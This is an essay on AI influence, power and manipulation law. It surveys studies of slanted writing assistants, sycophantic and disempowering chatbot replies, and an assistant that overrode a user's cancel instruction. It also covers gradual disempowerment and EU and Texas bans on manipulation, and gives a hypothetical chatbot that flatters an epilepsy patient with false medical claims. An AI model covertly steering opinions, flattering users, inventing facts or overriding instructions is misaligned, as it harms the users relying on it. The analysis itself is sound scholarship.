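A writing assistant suggests text while its user is working out what to say about a subject they have already chosen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

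Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and the assistant had more effect than similar material presented as static text.

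In the basic income experiment, also on a five-point scale, the hidden argument moved people by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. The writing assistants therefore shifted opinions about as much as the open conversation did, although Mor Naaman of Cornell University told Science News that few people realise AI is pushing them to think a certain way. The comparison is rough, because the issues differ and the writers were questioned soon after writing. But it suggests that covert influence can be strong on people who are still forming their opinions.

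*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers judged and built on the assistant's suggestions instead of searching their memories for something to say. They felt in control and didn't notice the assistant's influence.

In both large experiments, however, the researchers chose the slant. Their results show what effects a slant has, but not how often commercial assistants have one that nobody chose. It is reasonable to apply the results to accidental slants, since a writer might see the same suggestions in either case.

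Two studies come closer to influence that nobody designed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that when 2,939 people wrote with the help of three leading models, the help changed how readers perceived them and their opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an algorithm that had learned people's slight bias and exaggerated it. They changed their minds 32.72 per cent of the time when its answer differed from theirs and 0.3 per cent when it matched. Working with the algorithm also made their own judgements more biased.

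Wrong would classify accidental slants as influence rather than power. Lukes's answer depends on what developers could have found out, and these experiments make it harder for them to claim ignorance. Jakesch and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the opinions built into their models and engineer them more carefully. A company that followed this advice would be choosing its assistant's slant. If it chose one to change what users think, even Wrong would count the result as power.

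An outsider would struggle to tell that company from one that had never thought about the matter, because the suggestions could be identical. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers change. This could detect a sudden change like the one in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. It would be less useful for detecting a slant that had been there from the start, and it would not reveal the reason for the slant in either case.

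### Judgement that users hand over

People also ask chatbots to influence them. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to find conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, give up her own moral judgement, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect her values.

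Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

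These figures describe potential harm. The researchers could identify actual harm only when a user gave some sign of it. In 0.048 per cent of conversations a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. Users said things like "it wasn't me" about such messages. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

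Users often began the process themselves by asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should text back, and many seem to have sent the answer word for word. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, often because they already regretted it.

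OpenAI's update seems to have rewarded flattery, but it is less clear that Anthropic's training rewards disempowering replies. Anthropic's preference model sometimes favoured such replies, but using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies hardly changed the share that were disempowering. On that evidence, the training does little to encourage or prevent this influence.

Transcripts cannot show whether Claude has an aim beyond answering the question, and nothing in the study suggests that Anthropic wanted to take over its users' judgement. But Anthropic's researchers have published the rates, so the company can now foresee more such conversations every day, much as the editor in version 3 foresaw the fear. Lukes would call this influence power where its effects are significant, and so would Wrong if foresight is enough. On Abizadeh's view, power over someone can be welcome to her, so it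 can exist even when a user asked for the advice.

A chatbot can also change a decision that its user has already made. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that use earlier conversations to overrule a current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension when instructed to cancel. Three quarters of the people in that situation sent it, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

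Eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's views on basic income, but a single altered letter changed what most of these people did, in 11 cases without changing what they wanted. This suggests that the size of a covert effect depends heavily on how much of the task the user has delegated. The experiment doesn't show whether a commercial assistant would make the change on purpose, because Yang had fixed the assistant's behaviour in advance.

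### Losing influence when nobody takes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because they need human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending amounts to about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that depends on taxing its citizens needs them to be productive and to cooperate.

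Suppose that AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that keeps its human staff then loses business to one that doesn't. Workers no longer receive most of the income, so their choices as consumers count for less. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and if it supports them with benefits, it gains leverage over them. Companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising to speed up the process. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems".

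In this scenario, people mainly lose the power to do things, and nobody need gain a matching amount of power over them. Wrong's definition would cover a company that successfully lobbied for a particular law, but not the overall result, which nobody intended. Lukes would look for officials or executives who could have stopped it. Hayward's approach fits best because she counts constraints that arise from many separate decisions. But she also requires that people be able to change the constraint. If the loss of influence became irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, it would no longer count as power on her test, even though the loss would then be most complete.

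The argument is a forecast, and present evidence bears on it only indirectly. *Who's in Charge?* suggests an intermediate stage where people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it. If the work of these human-AI teams systematically departed from human values, economically important work would drift away from those values, even though people still did part of it. The low rates in the Claude conversations don't show that this is happening.

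*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs still have votes and could use them to slow AI down. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will use their wealth to influence voters, and that a country which holds back will fall behind its rivals. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it has to. The comparison with pensioners is not conclusive either, because governments that court pensioners still depend on other people's work.

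To find out whether people are losing influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular culture that people still create. A statistician could collect all these figures without knowing what any company or AI system intended.

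## Laws that ask about purpose and laws that ask about effect

Legislators who want to ban manipulation by AI have to decide whether a regulator must prove that somebody meant to manipulate. The European Union began with a test of purpose and later extended it to effects. Texas's first bill copied the European wording on effects, but the law that passed covers only intended effects.

### How the European ban came to cover effects

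The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The proposal banned systems that use subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a harmful way. This ban would not have covered a recommender that polarised its users as a by-product, because nobody built it to polarise them and its posts were not subliminal.

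A later draft replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of", but still covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. The final wording of Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups.

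The ban no longer requires a purpose of distorting behaviour, because the effect is now enough, but it describes the technique with the word "purposefully", which was not in the 2021 proposal. A company could therefore argue that its system distorted people's behaviour, but not by any purposefully manipulative technique.

The Commission says that no human has to intend the manipulation. A technique qualifies if someone designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so. A system may learn such techniques from training data full of manipulation, or because manipulating people leads them to rate the system highly. But the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. It also treats deceptive techniques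 as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply, although the grammar of the Act would allow either reading. Giving people false information can therefore be enough if it deceives them.

### Impaired decisions and significant harm

The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Dahl's definition of power also compares what someone does with what they would otherwise have done. The impairment requirement allows ordinary persuasion. The Commission tells regulators to consider an average member of the affected group, or particular individuals if the system tailors its messages to them.

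Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's criteria for significance include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, so bruises would not normally qualify. Regulators should also ask whether the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) or the deployer (which uses it professionally) could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

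The Act's recitals explain its articles but are not themselves rules. According to *Recital 29*, a regulator may be unable to assume that a company intended to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. This remark is odd because an effect can trigger the ban, and a regulator who relies on the effect does not need to assume an intention. In practice it excuses accidents, such as the newspaper editor's page that became frightening only because of a storm. The recital also states that the company need not have intended the harm.

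On the Commission's reading, Article 5(1)(a) is closer to Lukes than to Wrong, because it holds an agent responsible for significant effects that the agent could have foreseen and prevented. But the Commission also wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. That is in tension with its broad interpretation of "purposefully". The guidelines are not binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, so a court could take a different view.

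The ban has little enforcement history. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in another part of its series that nobody had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* include new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, later deadlines for high-risk systems, and simpler paperwork for smaller firms. None of the listed changes concerns manipulation.

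The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a broader rule, but it applies to fewer companies. Article 25 forbids online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing or running their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 describes "dark patterns" as practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect". One example it gives is a service that is much harder to cancel than to join. A regulator does not have to identify a special technique or prove significant harm, and it makes no difference whether a designer made the cancel button hard to find deliberately or by oversight. However, Article 25 does not apply to practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers.

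### How Texas moved from effect to aim

The first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, proposed by the state legislator Capriglione, took its ban on manipulation almost word for word from the EU. It would have prohibited manipulative techniques "with the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behavior" of people. A later bill dropped this language. As introduced in the Texas Legislature, that bill applied to systems "intentionally developed or deployed to incite or encourage" certain kinds of harm. It would also have banned AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, but this provision was later removed.

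Section 552.052 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" commit physical self-harm, including suicide, harm someone else, or engage in criminal activity. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

The legislature therefore narrowed the ban in two ways. The ban now depends on aims rather than effects, and it covers a short list of acts rather than significant harm of any kind. Suppose a firm designs a chatbot to frighten pensioners into buying worthless vitamins. The firm's aim is clear, but this section does not apply because the chatbot does not encourage anyone to commit self-harm, violence or a crime. A prosecutor would have to use ordinary consumer law.

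The same statute similarly forbids developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

Only a "person" can break the Texas rule on manipulation. That includes a company but presumably not software, so an objective that a system picked up in training would not count. A prosecutor might try to argue otherwise, because the phrase "a manner that intentionally aims" is loose. She could also cite a clause in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the bill that became law, under which courts should construe the statute broadly to promote its purposes. But a court would have to construe it very broadly to find an intentional aim that no human had.

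Enforcement is also gentler than in the EU. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not, with further daily penalties if a violation continues. A company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence.

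### A chatbot that talks people out of treatment

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot to earn good ratings from its users. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so the chatbot becomes more agreeable. A man with epilepsy tells it that his tablets make him drowsy and that he is thinking of giving them up. The chatbot praises him for listening to his body and tells him, wrongly, that adults usually outgrow seizures. He gives the reply a thumbs-up, stops taking the tablets and has a seizure on the stairs. Several hundred other users abandon treatments after similar conversations. Nobody at the company planned this or knew about it.

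A European regulator would find it hardest to prove that the technique was purposeful. The company could argue that the man gave his thumbs-up before he stopped taking the tablets, so the system had no instrumental control incentive on his treatment and the effect was incidental. The regulator could reply that training had strengthened the flattery because it influenced users' behaviour, by getting them to press a button. If the technique was purposeful, the regulator would only need to show that it had the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission's remark about systems that learn to manipulate people for good ratings supports the regulator, but it does not settle whether the technique must aim at the same behaviour that it distorts.

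The false statement about seizures might be easier for the regulator to use, because a deceptive technique need not be purposeful. The Commission would excuse some of the false information that chatbots invent, particularly if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, but it means this excuse for systems outside sensitive fields such as health. The company would say that it never offered the chatbot as a medical product, to which the regulator would reply that people ask it about their medicines every day.

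The regulator must then show that the chatbot changed the man's decision. He was already thinking of stopping, and some of the others would have stopped anyway. The best evidence would be a comparison with users of a less agreeable version, which the company is best placed to make. The Commission, however, considers it enough that a system can distort some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the provider took no appropriate precautions. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, which requires the technique to cause a decision.

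Harm would be the easiest condition to meet. A seizure on the stairs is a serious harm, and since OpenAI explained how GPT-4o became sycophantic, few developers could say that nobody foresaw the danger of training on ratings. The Commission gives the similar example of a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack. It considers such a system illegal even if the provider intended none of this.

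Under the AI Act, therefore, the regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended the man to stop his treatment. She can rely on an objective instead of an effect, and the objective can be the provider's, the deployer's or even one that the system itself implicitly pursues. The company's best defence would be its precautions. If it had tested the chatbot on questions about medicines and retrained it after bad answers, the company might escape the ban even though some users still came to harm.

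In Texas, the attorney general would have to prove that the company intentionally aimed to encourage physical self-harm, but its only aim was to satisfy users. If an engineer then circulated a chart of how many users had abandoned their treatment, and the managers changed nothing, the managers would be practically certain that more users would follow. That amounts to indirect intent, but "aims" most naturally refers to direct intent. Even if the company wanted people to give up their tablets, because it sold a herbal remedy, the attorney general would still have to persuade a court that stopping them is "physical self-harm", even though the man wanted to feel less drowsy, not to hurt himself.

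The Digital Services Act would probably not help him either because, unlike an online platform, a chatbot that answers one user in private does not spread users' content to the public.

### What each law misses

The Texas ban does not cover nearly all incidental influence, including side effects that a company knows about and could cheaply prevent. Its supporters can say that developers know what it forbids. A service with a hundred million conversations a day will sometimes tell a sick person what he wants to hear, however careful its makers are, and it would be unfair to punish them for every case. That is a good argument against a law that counts every effect, but a weaker one against the AI Act, which lets a company defend itself by showing that it took care. In Texas, a company without an unlawful aim does not need to have taken any care.

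A strict test of aims has one advantage over a test of foresight. The Texas company can count how many users drop their treatment without increasing its liability under this section, because knowing the number does not give it the forbidden aim. It therefore has no legal reason to avoid opening its letters, although the section doesn't encourage it to open them either.

The AI Act does not cover influence that does no significant harm to anyone in particular. The experiment with covert arguments about basic income had an explicit aim and a hidden technique, but a shift of one percentage point in opinion would be hard to present as a significant harm. The Texas law would not cover it either, because nobody was encouraging violence or crime. A recommender whose most enticing posts happen to polarise people might also fall outside both laws, since it may use no manipulative technique, and a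 reader who grows angrier at his neighbours has not obviously made a harmful decision.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). This charge concerns what OpenAI told its customers, so the states can pursue it without arguing that anyone at the company wanted users to be harmed.

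The eight states suing OpenAI do allege a purpose behind ChatGPT's manner. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat this sycophancy as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

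The states allege that OpenAI knew of the risk of the resulting harms, which include dangerous medical advice. They accuse it of failing to disclose known risks and cite whistleblowers to show that it should have been aware of the dangers. The headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the phrase "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct", which combines two different states of mind. Florida, which sued in June, alleges something close to recklessness. Its Attorney General's Office says OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

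OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. The states have not yet proved their case. If they are right, OpenAI used agreeableness much as the editor used fear to sell papers, when he accepted the changed votes as a side effect. Proof that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's agreeableness to influence users would help a European regulator show a "purposefully manipulative" technique. That proof would not be enough for the Texas ban, because a company that wants people to trust its chatbot and keep talking to it is not aiming at self-harm, violence or crime.
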